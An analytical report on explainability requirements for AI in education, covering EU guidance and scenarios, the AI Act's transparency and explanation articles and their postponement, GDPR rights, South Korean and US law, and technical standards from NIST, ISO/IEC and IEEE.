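The report also lists qualities that any explanation should have. Explanations should be in plain language, with more detail available on request. They should state their limitations and how confident the system is, and tell people who is responsible and whom to contact. Similar cases should receive similar explanations.

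Some of the report's examples are usefully specific. One, for curriculum designers, is a hypothetical tutoring system that warns, "Female students receive 30% fewer advanced tasks than male peers with equivalent performance." An auditor could check this against the records, but could not check a promise that the system is fair and transparent.

The report applies these ideas to three fictional scenarios. In the first, Emil, who is 16, fails a history project worth a large part of his final grade because an AI detector flagged it as machine-written. Bellas and colleagues want the supplier to explain which features of the text, such as sentence structure and word frequency, led the detector to flag it. This would help the teacher understand the flag but do little for Emil, who might learn that his sentences resemble a chatbot's and still be unable to prove he wrote them. He would benefit more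 from the report's other recommendations, which are that schools should give students a way to appeal, keep a human involved in the decision, and avoid setting the kind of unsupervised work that makes schools want a detector.

The second scenario is about Julia, a third-grader with mild dyslexia who is learning English as a second language. Her digital textbook adapts to her pace and predicts that she may confuse 47 with 74. A local explanation would let her teacher check that the textbook is adapting to her dyslexia and not to a wrong prediction about her. This is a good use of an explanation, because the teacher knows Julia and can correct the system. But under the recommendations that follow, the supplier should explain how features "correlate with AI-generated text". That makes sense for Emil's detector but not for a maths and English textbook, and the sentence seems to have been copied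 from his scenario.

In the third, a university finds that its essay grader consistently gives lower scores to students from diverse linguistic backgrounds. The report suggests asking the supplier for two kinds of analysis. Permutation feature importance shuffles the values of one feature, such as vocabulary range, among the essays and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A large drop means that the model relies heavily on that feature. A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted score changes as a feature such as grammatical complexity increases. (If the grader is a transformer, someone first has to describe the essays in terms of such features, as Hemenway and Wolfe did.)

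A supplier could clearly either fulfil or refuse these requests. But the staff in the scenario discovered the problem by comparing marks. The analyses might help them find its cause, and the report advises them to stop using the system in the meantime.

The closing table of recommendations is much vaguer than the scenarios. It lists 13 actions for educators, school leaders and policy-makers. School leaders should "select AI tools that follow XAI [explainable AI] principles", and policy-makers should fund training, computing power and open teaching materials. None of the actions is for developers, even though the scenarios require a great deal of them.

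### A score for explainability

The European Digital Education Hub held a workshop with 31 experts in Brussels on 17 and 18 October 2024. According to the Hub's *Insights from the community workshop on explainable AI in education*, one of their six recommendations was an "explainability score" to help educators choose systems that are transparent and understandable. The experts also proposed adapting SELFIE, an existing EU self-assessment tool, to measure AI transparency.

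The published summary does not say what the score would measure, who would award it or what a passing score would be. These are difficult to define because the working group's own scheme has four dimensions with two options each, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. A grading system might give the head teacher an excellent global explanation but give the student nothing useful, and a single number would hide that difference. The score might also reward a system for producing many fluent explanations, whether or not they were faithful.

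A test might give a better score. Teachers could receive essays with the grader's marks and explanations, with some of the marks wrong, and the score could depend on how many errors they caught compared with teachers who saw only the marks. This would cost more than a questionnaire, but one test could serve every school considering the product.

### Transparency as something students owe

In guidance on generative AI, "transparency" often has a different meaning altogether. It means that students say whether and how they used a chatbot.

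In the 2022 edition of the EU guidelines, all the questions on transparency were about the system. In the 2026 edition, one of the ten questions is whether teachers require students to disclose their use of AI, and academic integrity has become one of the five ethical considerations. The European Commission suggests that students indicate their AI use when they submit work, and says such procedures promote transparency. Most of the transparency section is still about systems and decisions. The guidelines also ask whether students and parents know what role AI plays in decisions, and whether they can object or opt out where appropriate.

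Some universities ask students to disclose their use of AI. Under Stanford's policy, students should treat help from generative AI like help from another person unless the instructor says otherwise, and disclose it when in doubt. The University of Sydney allows AI in many assignments but expects students to acknowledge it. Neither rule gives students information about how a chatbot produced its answer.

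Published reviews suggest that this focus is common. In *Generative AI tools and assessment* (2023), Moorhouse, Yeo and Wan found guidelines at just under half of the world's 50 top-ranked universities. The guidelines covered academic integrity, assessment design and communication with students. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, McDonald and colleagues examined the policies of 116 American research universities and found that 63% encouraged the use of generative AI and 41% offered detailed classroom guidance.

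Neither review measured how often "transparency" referred to students and how often to systems, so they can't settle the question. Both also describe the first policies written after ChatGPT's release, many of which universities have since revised. The most likely reading is that university policies on generative AI mostly treat transparency as a duty of students, whereas the guidance from the EU, UNESCO and Australia covers both students and systems. The duties on students are usually more precise than those concerning systems. For example, North Carolina's scale for assignments has students submit links to their chats, which is a more detailed record than the supplier of an essay grader would provide by following any of the non-binding documents in the first table.

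A practical reason for this is that a university can discipline its students but not OpenAI, and students often use chatbots that the university never bought. This reason is weaker when the university buys the software, since it can then require explanations in the contract. Disclosure also helps teachers, who can give better feedback when they know which parts of an essay came from a chatbot, but it doesn't tell a student why a machine gave them a low mark.

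### The case for light guidance, and its cost to teachers

There are good reasons to keep guidance for teachers light. Teachers know their pupils and subjects, and a tool that is useful in one class may be useless in another. Some schools choose their own software, while others receive whatever the authorities buy. The EU also has a legal reason, because member states are responsible for the content of teaching and the organisation of their school systems. The Commission can therefore advise teachers but not instruct them.

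Fast change is another reason, as it was for the national strategies. The first EU edition needed replacing within four years, and the second was partly out of date soon after it appeared. The Commission completed that text in November 2025, and it gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties. That date has since moved to December 2027.

Demanding more explanations could also do harm. Bellas and colleagues warn that teachers' time "could easily be taken up" by difficult systems, or by trying to explain them to learners. That would leave less time for teaching. They also warn that people may come to think explanations can solve problems they can't, or matter more than the problems themselves.

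The argument against light guidance is that it tends to leave teachers to find out whether the software works. Developers of traditional educational software judged whether their method suited its purpose while they were building it. The European Commission observes in its guidelines that, with general-purpose AI, this task is "shifting from developers to educational professionals and teachers". McDonald and colleagues raised a similar concern about American universities, where the guidance often implied that staff should substantially revise how they teach.

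Some of these tasks are beyond a teacher, however conscientious. One of the EU's fairness questions is whether the teacher can assess if a tool affects different groups of students equitably. Suppose an essay grader gives students who are still learning the language 3 marks too few on average. A teacher with 30 students, six of them language learners, marks every essay as well and compares the results. If the gap between the two marks varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

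$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 4.6$$

The bias is smaller than the standard error, so the teacher could not tell it from chance. A supplier with 5,000 double-marked essays, 1,000 of them by language learners, would have a standard error of about 0.35 and would almost certainly detect the bias. These figures are invented, but larger samples do make bias easier to detect. It is also wasteful for thousands of schools to investigate the same product separately.

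The arguments for light guidance are mostly about teaching, and they don't justify lenient rules for suppliers. A ministry can let teachers decide how to use an automated grader and still require the supplier to publish the grader's error rates for each group of students. Rapid changes in the technology are a reason not to prescribe a particular explanation method, but a duty to report how often a product is wrong would apply to both chatbots and older graders.

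England's product safety standards are one attempt to divide the work this way. They are addressed mainly to suppliers, but they too are only guidance. Schools that want something binding can write their questions into the contract. A single school may have too little bargaining power to insist on good answers, but a ministry or a large group of schools could refuse to buy from a supplier that can't give them.

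## Legal duties to explain AI decisions in education

The second premise is that the requirement binds someone for the systems schools use. This matters when a school can't negotiate good answers from a supplier and has to rely on the law. In the EU, two laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly as products, as other EU laws do for toys or lifts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act covers only some educational software, and most of its relevant duties do not apply yet. The GDPR already applies, but its strongest right to an explanation covers only decisions that a machine made more or less alone.

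### The four educational uses

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For an essay-grading system, the provider is normally the software company and the deployer is the school. The Act applies to providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

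The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. Educational software usually falls into this category through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The duties do not cover a system whose purpose is missing from the list, however much harm it could do. Point 3 lists four educational uses, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification give examples of each.

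| Use in Annex III, point 3 | High-risk, according to the draft | Not high-risk, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions | Software that decides who is eligible for a scholarship | A university chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
| (b) Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for tests that count | A pronunciation tool that only the learner uses |
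| (c) Assessing what level of education someone should receive | A classifier that recommends placements for pupils with special needs | Course suggestions based on interests that students enter themselves |
| (d) Monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Remote exam monitoring | Cameras that look for bullying in the cafeteria |

A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, and adding a human reviewer does not change it. A supplier therefore cannot avoid this classification by stating that its grader only "proposes" marks and that the teacher decides. Using AI to infer students' emotions in educational institutions has been banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

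The Commission divides use (b) by whether the assessment is summative or formative. If our student's essay counts towards a final grade, even as one of several intermediate marks, the grader is high-risk. Tutoring systems, adaptive exercises and learning analytics that only support learning are not high-risk. Tools that students choose to use on their own are also not high-risk, unless they lead to a recognised qualification.

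This distinction is sensible, but it is doubtful whether the Act makes it. The full wording of use (b) covers evaluating learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive exercise program fits this wording because it evaluates what a pupil has learned and uses the result to choose the next exercise. The draft mentions recommending remedial modules as one purpose of such an evaluation, yet three paragraphs later it excludes adaptive learning systems from the high-risk category. A court could reasonably decide that the words about steering must cover more than final grades.

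The Commission's guidelines for educators, published the same year, list tracking students' progress as a high-risk use. The two documents therefore conflict on whether a learning analytics dashboard is high-risk. The classification draft is newer and much more detailed, so it is probably the better guide to how regulators will behave. But neither document binds a court, and the educators' guidelines may be closer to the wording of the Act.

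The narrower reading leaves out some systems that can do serious damage:

- **Detectors of AI-written text.** The draft puts plagiarism checks on homework and essays outside use (d), because they take place after the student has handed in the work and not during a test. The same reasoning would exclude the detector that got Emil, the 16-year-old in the European Digital Education Hub's scenario, a fail in history. His best argument would be that the detector helped to determine a grade and so falls under use (b).
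- **Dropout predictors.** A system like Wisconsin's doesn't grade, admit or place anyone. The draft would probably treat it as learning analytics that gives teachers information, despite the large racial differences in its false alarms. It might become high-risk if a school used the predictions to decide which courses a pupil could take.

These classifications are still provisional. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, and the Commission released the draft for consultation on 19 May. It does not seem to have published a final version.

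### Exemptions, and the exception for profiling

A provider can still argue that a listed system is harmless. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets any one of four conditions, and the draft gives an educational example of each.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Calculating a weighted average of marks that teachers have given |
| It improves the result of something a human has finished | Checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording |
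| It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them | Flagging a teacher who suddenly marks similar work much lower |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating and indexing the documents in an application |

All four conditions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision. An essay grader is unlikely to meet any of them, because even a suggested mark is an evaluation of the case. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and would assess connected modules as a single system, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting its grader into a "text analyser" and a "score calculator".

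However, the provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt. It must enter an exempt system in an EU database, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that a 2026 amendment kept this duty but reduced the information required. Lawmakers deleted two items, including a short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk. The provider must still state which condition for exemption it relies on, but a parents' group that wanted to challenge the exemption would have found the reasons more useful.

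The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, interests or behaviour. Predicting from a pupil's record how well they would do in an advanced class is profiling, but sorting application forms by the year group they mention is not. The Commission expects that systems in the four educational uses will often profile students, and gives the software that assigns children to schools by address and siblings as one example.

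One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this. During an online test, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to check whether the student's typing and mouse movements match known cheating patterns. The draft treats this system as exempt on the grounds that it improves a completed human activity. But the system evaluates an individual's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling, and a suspicion is not really a completed assessment. If the final version keeps this example, suppliers of exam-monitoring software will have an incentive to have a human supervisor flag students first so that their systems qualify for the exemption.

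The profiling rule keeps listed systems in the high-risk category but doesn't add unlisted ones to it. A dropout predictor profiles pupils, but this affects its classification only if it also serves one of the four uses.

### What the Act requires

Suppose that our essay grader is high-risk. Six articles then determine who has to explain what.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the grader's operation transparent enough for the school to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups of people. The instructions must also describe the grader's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose grader has no such ability could probably comply by saying so.

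Article 14 requires the provider to design the grader so that the supervising teacher can oversee it. The teacher should be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse a mark, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require them.

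Article 26 requires the school to follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The school must also tell students that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists with the decision. This notice doesn't explain the decision, but students need it to know that there is a system they can ask about.

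Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public school, or a private one that provides a public service, to assess an AI grader's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, describes the duty as applying whenever public authorities use high-risk systems. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. The school must send the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't have to send them to parents.

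**Article 50** of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people who use a chatbot can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk, so it covers tutoring chatbots too. It is the Act's main transparency duty for most of these tutors, but it doesn't require that pupils be told why the tutor gave a particular answer.

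**Article 86** is the Act's right to explanation. A student can demand from the school "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision.

None of these articles explicitly requires a model to be explainable. Article 13 comes closest, but it asks whether a deployer can use the output properly, and a school might manage that with good accuracy figures and no explanation of how the model works. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. In response, the law mainly requires documentation, testing and supervision of such systems, and does not keep them off the market.

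### Who can use Article 86

The right to explanation has several conditions, and lawyers disagree about most of them. The fullest treatment is an opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry by Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. (Wendehorst isn't a neutral observer. She had earlier proposed individual rights of this kind to the same ministry, and the opinion credits those proposals with at least an indirect influence on the article.)

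The right to an explanation applies only if the system is high-risk, so most commentators think an exemption under Article 6(3) also removes the right. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree where the system is exempt as the provider designed it. But they argue that a school can't use a high-risk grading system, claim to have used it only for preparatory work, and refuse to explain on that basis. Otherwise deployers could remove the right whenever they chose.

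The school must also have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader reading that includes any use that could substantially influence the result. They argue that the GDPR already covers decisions in which a human plays almost no part, particularly since an EU court ruling of December 2023, and that lawmakers wouldn't have created a right that adds nothing.

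The timing weakens that argument. Negotiators reached their political deal on the AI Act one day after the ruling, so they are very unlikely to have chosen the wording with it in mind. The article's purpose supports the broader reading better. If a teacher glances at a suggested mark of 50 and confirms it, the teacher has formally made the decision, but the student needs an explanation just as much as when the system decides alone.

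Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing a diploma would very likely qualify, but a low mark on a single essay is less certain to. If the essay is worth 10% of the final mark, getting 50 instead of 60 lowers the final mark by one point. That matters little to most students, but a student who ends up half a point below the pass mark fails because of it. So an AI grading system can be high-risk even if many of the students whose work it marks have no right to an explanation.

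Even a successful request might produce less than the student hopes. The school could answer: "The software proposed 50 on the basis of your essay's structure and use of evidence. Your teacher read the essay and agreed. The main reason was that two of your three arguments had no evidence." If this is true, it probably satisfies Article 86, because the student learns what part the software played and has something specific to dispute. But the answer doesn't explain how the model arrived at 50. The school has to provide the explanation, but it didn't build the grader, so it can pass on only what the provider has given it.

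The Act sets no specific fine for ignoring Article 86 and leaves penalties to the member states. A student could also sue for damages but, as Wendehorst and Dorffner point out, the loss would mainly be a poorer chance of challenging the decision, which is hard to value in money. They also note a gap for people who only suspect that a school used AI. To close it, they argue that a school should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used AI, such as the widespread use of such software in the sector. No court has yet confirmed this. The Commission does not seem to have published guidelines on Article 86 either, and the Act does not require it to.

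### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to the final text (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July.

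The official reasons were that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers gave themselves more time without fixing this.

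SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* emphasises that the postponement is selective. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. These provisions now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The date for Article 50 did not change, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that its duties are in force, apart from a short transition for marking AI-generated content.

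The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right to explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the duties that support it take effect. Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use the right yet.

First, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. It is odd to call systems high-risk before any rule classifies them as such, though a student could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists.

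The second obstacle is more serious. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date of December 2027 only if those systems undergo significant design changes on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the provision's only express exception is for the article on banned practices. Read literally, it therefore rules out Article 86 for every grader in use today, until the grader undergoes such changes. A court might read the provision as covering product requirements and not students' rights, which would give the August 2026 date some effect. Until a court does, a student who relies on Article 86 will probably lose.

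The same provision will also exempt some systems sold after 2027, because the test is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain in a recital. If a company sells its grading system to one school in November 2027, it can sell the same design to a thousand more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no final deadline. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so it is not certain that every state school or public university counts as one.

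Few AI products stay the same for long. A grader built on a commercial language model may get a new model every few months. If a new model changed the marks, replacing the old one could well count as a significant change, though suppliers will have an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

### What the GDPR already gives students

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers every essay grader that processes a named student's work. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Students can therefore request a copy of both. The same presumably applies to comments generated by software.

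Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. If the exception comes from a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A recital adds that such decisions should not concern children.

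Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know that such a decision-making process exists, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its likely consequences for them.

Both provisions depend on the word "solely". A decision is not solely automated if a teacher with the authority to change the mark really considers the essay, but it is if the teacher approves whatever appears on the screen. In December 2023, the Court ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan. It held that this score was itself an automated decision, even though a bank decided on the loan, because the bank drew strongly on the score.

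This could help our student. If teachers nearly always accept the grader's marks, the student can argue that the mark of 50 was already the decision. But the analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA was an independent company that scored people for its own business, whereas a software supplier usually processes essays on the school's behalf. A court might also be more willing to believe that a teacher exercised judgment than that a bank clerk did.

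The leading case on what counts as meaningful information is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The Court settled three points:

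1. **The explanation must be about her.** The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to obtain the result. A general brochure about credit scoring would not do.
2. **She must be able to understand it.** Handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
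3. **Trade secrets are not a blanket excuse.** Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected this. A company that wants to keep something secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

The second point amounts to a test that a grader could pass or fail. For example, the short-answer scorer by Kim and colleagues adds up weights for the statements it finds in an answer. Suppose a student's total is 4.6, the next score band begins at 5.0, and a statement about the causes of the war would have added 0.7. That statement would have raised the total to 5.3, so the school can tell the student, "You would have reached the next band if you had explained what caused the war." This explanation is short and specific to the student, who can contest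 it if their answer did explain the causes.

If a grader is opaque, its supplier could change the essay, run the grader again and report the result, which would show how the grader responds to that change. But many changes are possible, and the Court didn't say which ones a company has to report, so a supplier could choose one that makes the grader look reasonable.

The trade secret point helps students less directly. A supplier can no longer refuse disclosure just by calling the information proprietary. But even for a single essay, a student may have to complain to an authority and wait, and might then see only part of the information.

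### What the student can demand, now and later

The table is for an essay that counts towards a final grade at a school in the EU. The last column is for a grader that goes on the market, or changes significantly, on or after 2 December 2027.

| The student wants | Today | With a new grader from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| To know that software was involved | A right if the decision was solely automated | A right even if the software only assisted the teacher |
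| A copy of the essay, the mark and the comments | A right under the GDPR | The same |
| The reasons for the mark of 50 | A right if the decision was solely automated and significant; Article 86 probably doesn't help yet | Also a right if a teacher decided on the basis of the grader's output and the effect was significant |
| A human to reconsider the mark | Generally a right if the decision was solely automated and significant | The same; the AI Act adds no right to a re-mark |
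| The grader's error rates for students like them | No specific right | No specific right, though the school should receive accuracy figures from the provider |

If the essay was only practice, the student can get the copy and very little else, now or later. The biggest change in 2027 will be for the many students whose teachers take some part in the marking. At present, a modest amount of human involvement can remove the right to an explanation. Under Article 86, it generally won't if the AI grader's output was still the main basis for the mark.

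The student has the strongest reason to challenge a mark but gets only an account of one decision. The provider's accuracy figures go to the school, and the results of the rights assessment go to the regulator. This arrangement may be acceptable if schools and regulators act on what they receive.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes the evaluation of students in kindergartens, primary schools and secondary schools, but not in universities, which the EU's list includes. The Korean law is more direct about explanation than the EU's AI Act. A business that offers high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to develop it. The law also states as a general principle that people affected by AI should be able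 to get a clear and meaningful explanation.

Both provisions apply only as far as is technically feasible, so the supplier of an opaque grader can easily argue that explaining its results is not feasible. The duties also fall only on businesses that develop or offer AI. A school that uses a grader probably counts as a customer, in which case nobody has a clear duty to answer the individual student. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since March 2024, Korea's data protection law has separately given people a right to request an explanation of fully automated decisions. Like the GDPR's, this right is little use once a teacher has taken a real part in the decision.

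The United States has no federal law on explaining AI decisions in schools. The closest is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which covers schools and universities that receive federal education funding. Schools must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and this right passes to students when they turn 18 or enter higher education. Under the regulations, schools must also respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret those records. If an AI grader's mark and comments are in the record, a family could ask what they mean.

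FERPA requires schools to interpret a student's record on request, and unlike the European rights, this duty doesn't depend on how automated the decision was. But it is far from clear that schools must also explain how the software that produced the record works. FERPA also lets families ask for inaccurate records to be corrected, but not dispute whether a teacher should have given a better grade. A student could use it to correct a 50 that should have been entered as 60, but not to argue that the essay deserved 60.

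Some states have gone further. Colorado's 2024 AI law was written to require organisations to give people the main reasons for adverse decisions, including those about educational opportunities, and a chance to correct the data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, and critics, including the governor who signed it, pressed for changes. The law is therefore mainly an example of what an American duty to explain could look like, rather than a protection students can count on.

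California's privacy regulations are more certain. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgment for certain significant decisions must tell people in advance and explain the technology's logic on request. Those decisions include admissions, expulsions, and the award of diplomas and certificates, but not ordinary essay marks. The rules bind larger for-profit businesses, so they could apply to a commercial college but not to a public school or a non-profit university. State laws of this kind also face federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

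## What technical standards specify

The AI Act requires a high-risk essay grader to be transparent enough for a school to interpret its output, but it gives no way to measure this. EU product laws usually leave such details to technical standards, written by committees of engineers, companies and other experts. A standard could supply the definite requirement that most strategies and guidelines lack, but the published standards mostly define terms, list methods or set rules for how a company manages its work.

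### From a principle to a test

A tester can pass or fail a grader on explainability once a standard fixes what kind of explanation is due, who receives it, how to measure it and what result counts as a pass. An invented clause shows what this could look like:

> With each mark, the grader shall give the student one change that would raise the mark by at least five points. A tester shall make the suggested change to each of 200 essays and resubmit them. The grader passes if at least 190 of the marks rise by five points or more.

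The student with 50 out of 100 might read, "Evidence for your second argument would add at least five points." The tester would add that evidence and check whether the score rises by at least five points. A sample of 200 such checks is large enough to distinguish more reliable graders from less reliable ones. A grader whose suggestions work 97% of the time would pass the whole test about 96% of the time, while one whose suggestions work 90% of the time would pass only about 1% of the time.

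However, a grader that gave five points for any extra paragraph could pass by advising everyone to write more. Its explanations would be accurate even though its marks were worthless, so the standard would also need a test of the marks.

### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, has divided explainability into parts that someone might measure. NIST described its 2020 draft as a way to start a conversation. The final report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312; Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), proposed four principles for systems that are supposed to be explainable. The tests in the table's last column are invented.

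| Principle | Meaning | A possible test of the essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for its output or process | Does every mark come with a reason? |
| Meaningful | The intended recipient can understand the explanation | Can students say, after reading it, what they should change? |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached the output | Does the mark change as the explanation implies when someone edits the essay? |
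| Knowledge limits | The system works only in conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | Does it decline to mark a poem, or an essay in the wrong language? |

The first principle sets no standard for how good an explanation must be, so "Your essay got 50 because of its overall quality" would satisfy it. A fluent but invented reason could satisfy both of the first two principles, because only the third requires the explanation to be true.

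Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. "You lost ten marks because your essay was short" might accurately explain a mark that was wrong. They note that researchers had established measures of accuracy for decisions but were still developing them for explanations. Researchers also had no settled way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful, because that depends on the audience. The report by Phillips and colleagues therefore gives a standards committee useful categories but no pass thresholds.

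The report also compares AI with people, whose explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable. A teacher who gave the essay 50 might sincerely cite its lack of evidence when tiredness or messy handwriting influenced the grade more. A standard that required perfectly accurate explanations from software would demand more than schools get from teachers. That might be justified, since one automated grader can repeat the same error thousands of times.

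A companion report, NISTIR 8367, covers the psychology. Nannini and colleagues mix up the two reports in their review. Its author, David Broniatowski, uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism behind an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means to someone with particular goals. Bellas and colleagues put interpretability on the technical side and explainability on the human side, which is nearly the reverse. A supplier and a school could therefore sign a contract that requires "interpretability" and expect different things.

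NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but only one of its 72 recommended outcomes is mainly about explainability. An organisation achieves that outcome by explaining, validating and documenting its model and interpreting the output in context, and it decides how much explanation is enough.

### Catalogues, headings and levels

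The international bodies ISO and IEC had published 44 AI standards by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Two of them, both from 2025, deal directly with explanation and transparency.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods of explaining AI systems and matches them to the aims of different groups, such as developers, policy-makers and end users. The supplier of an essay grader could use it to choose a method, but it sets few, if any, requirements that the supplier could fail to meet. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when experts can't yet agree on a full international standard.

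ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information someone might disclose about an AI system. It covers the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. For the grader, this could include its intended use, how its components fit together, the type of model and the origin of the training essays. Common headings make it easier for a school to compare suppliers and spot what one has left out, but they don't specify which facts a supplier must disclose, or to whom. International and European bodies processed the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), in parallel, so it could also become a European standard.

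IEEE, an international association of engineers, has come closer to a pass-or-fail test. Its standard IEEE 7001, approved in 2021, has separate scales from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. The table paraphrases the levels for users and treats the teacher as the user.

| Level | What the user gets | The essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A mark of 50 and no documentation |
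| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual with sample essays and their marks |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice mode in which teachers try out essays before using the grader for real |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did | The teacher clicks "Why 50?" and reads "Two of the three arguments have no evidence" |
| 4 | On request, an account of what the system would do in a given situation | The teacher asks what a source for the second argument would have added, and reads "About six marks" |
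| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | Comments throughout the essay, with more technical detail for a teacher who wants it |

A school could write "Level 3 for teachers" into a contract, and a tester could check whether the button exists. The school has to choose the level because the standard doesn't assign one to each type of product. It would also need to specify that students count as users, since they have the most at stake but don't operate the grader.

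A tester can check that a button exists much more easily than whether the explanation it displays is true. IEEE defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, but the levels include no measure of honesty, so a Level 3 explanation could be plausible but made up. Level 4 is easier to verify because the tester can add the source, resubmit the essay and see whether it gains about six marks.

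IEEE 2894, from 2024, is a guide to explainable AI. It offers an architecture for building explanation methods into a system, and covers the types of method, where to use them and how to evaluate them. In IEEE's terminology, a "guide" suggests options and imposes no requirements, so a supplier that advertises a grader as "in line with IEEE 2894" has promised very little.

### A certificate for the company

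Schools are more likely to see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn one, a company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An outside auditor checks that these exist and that staff follow them.

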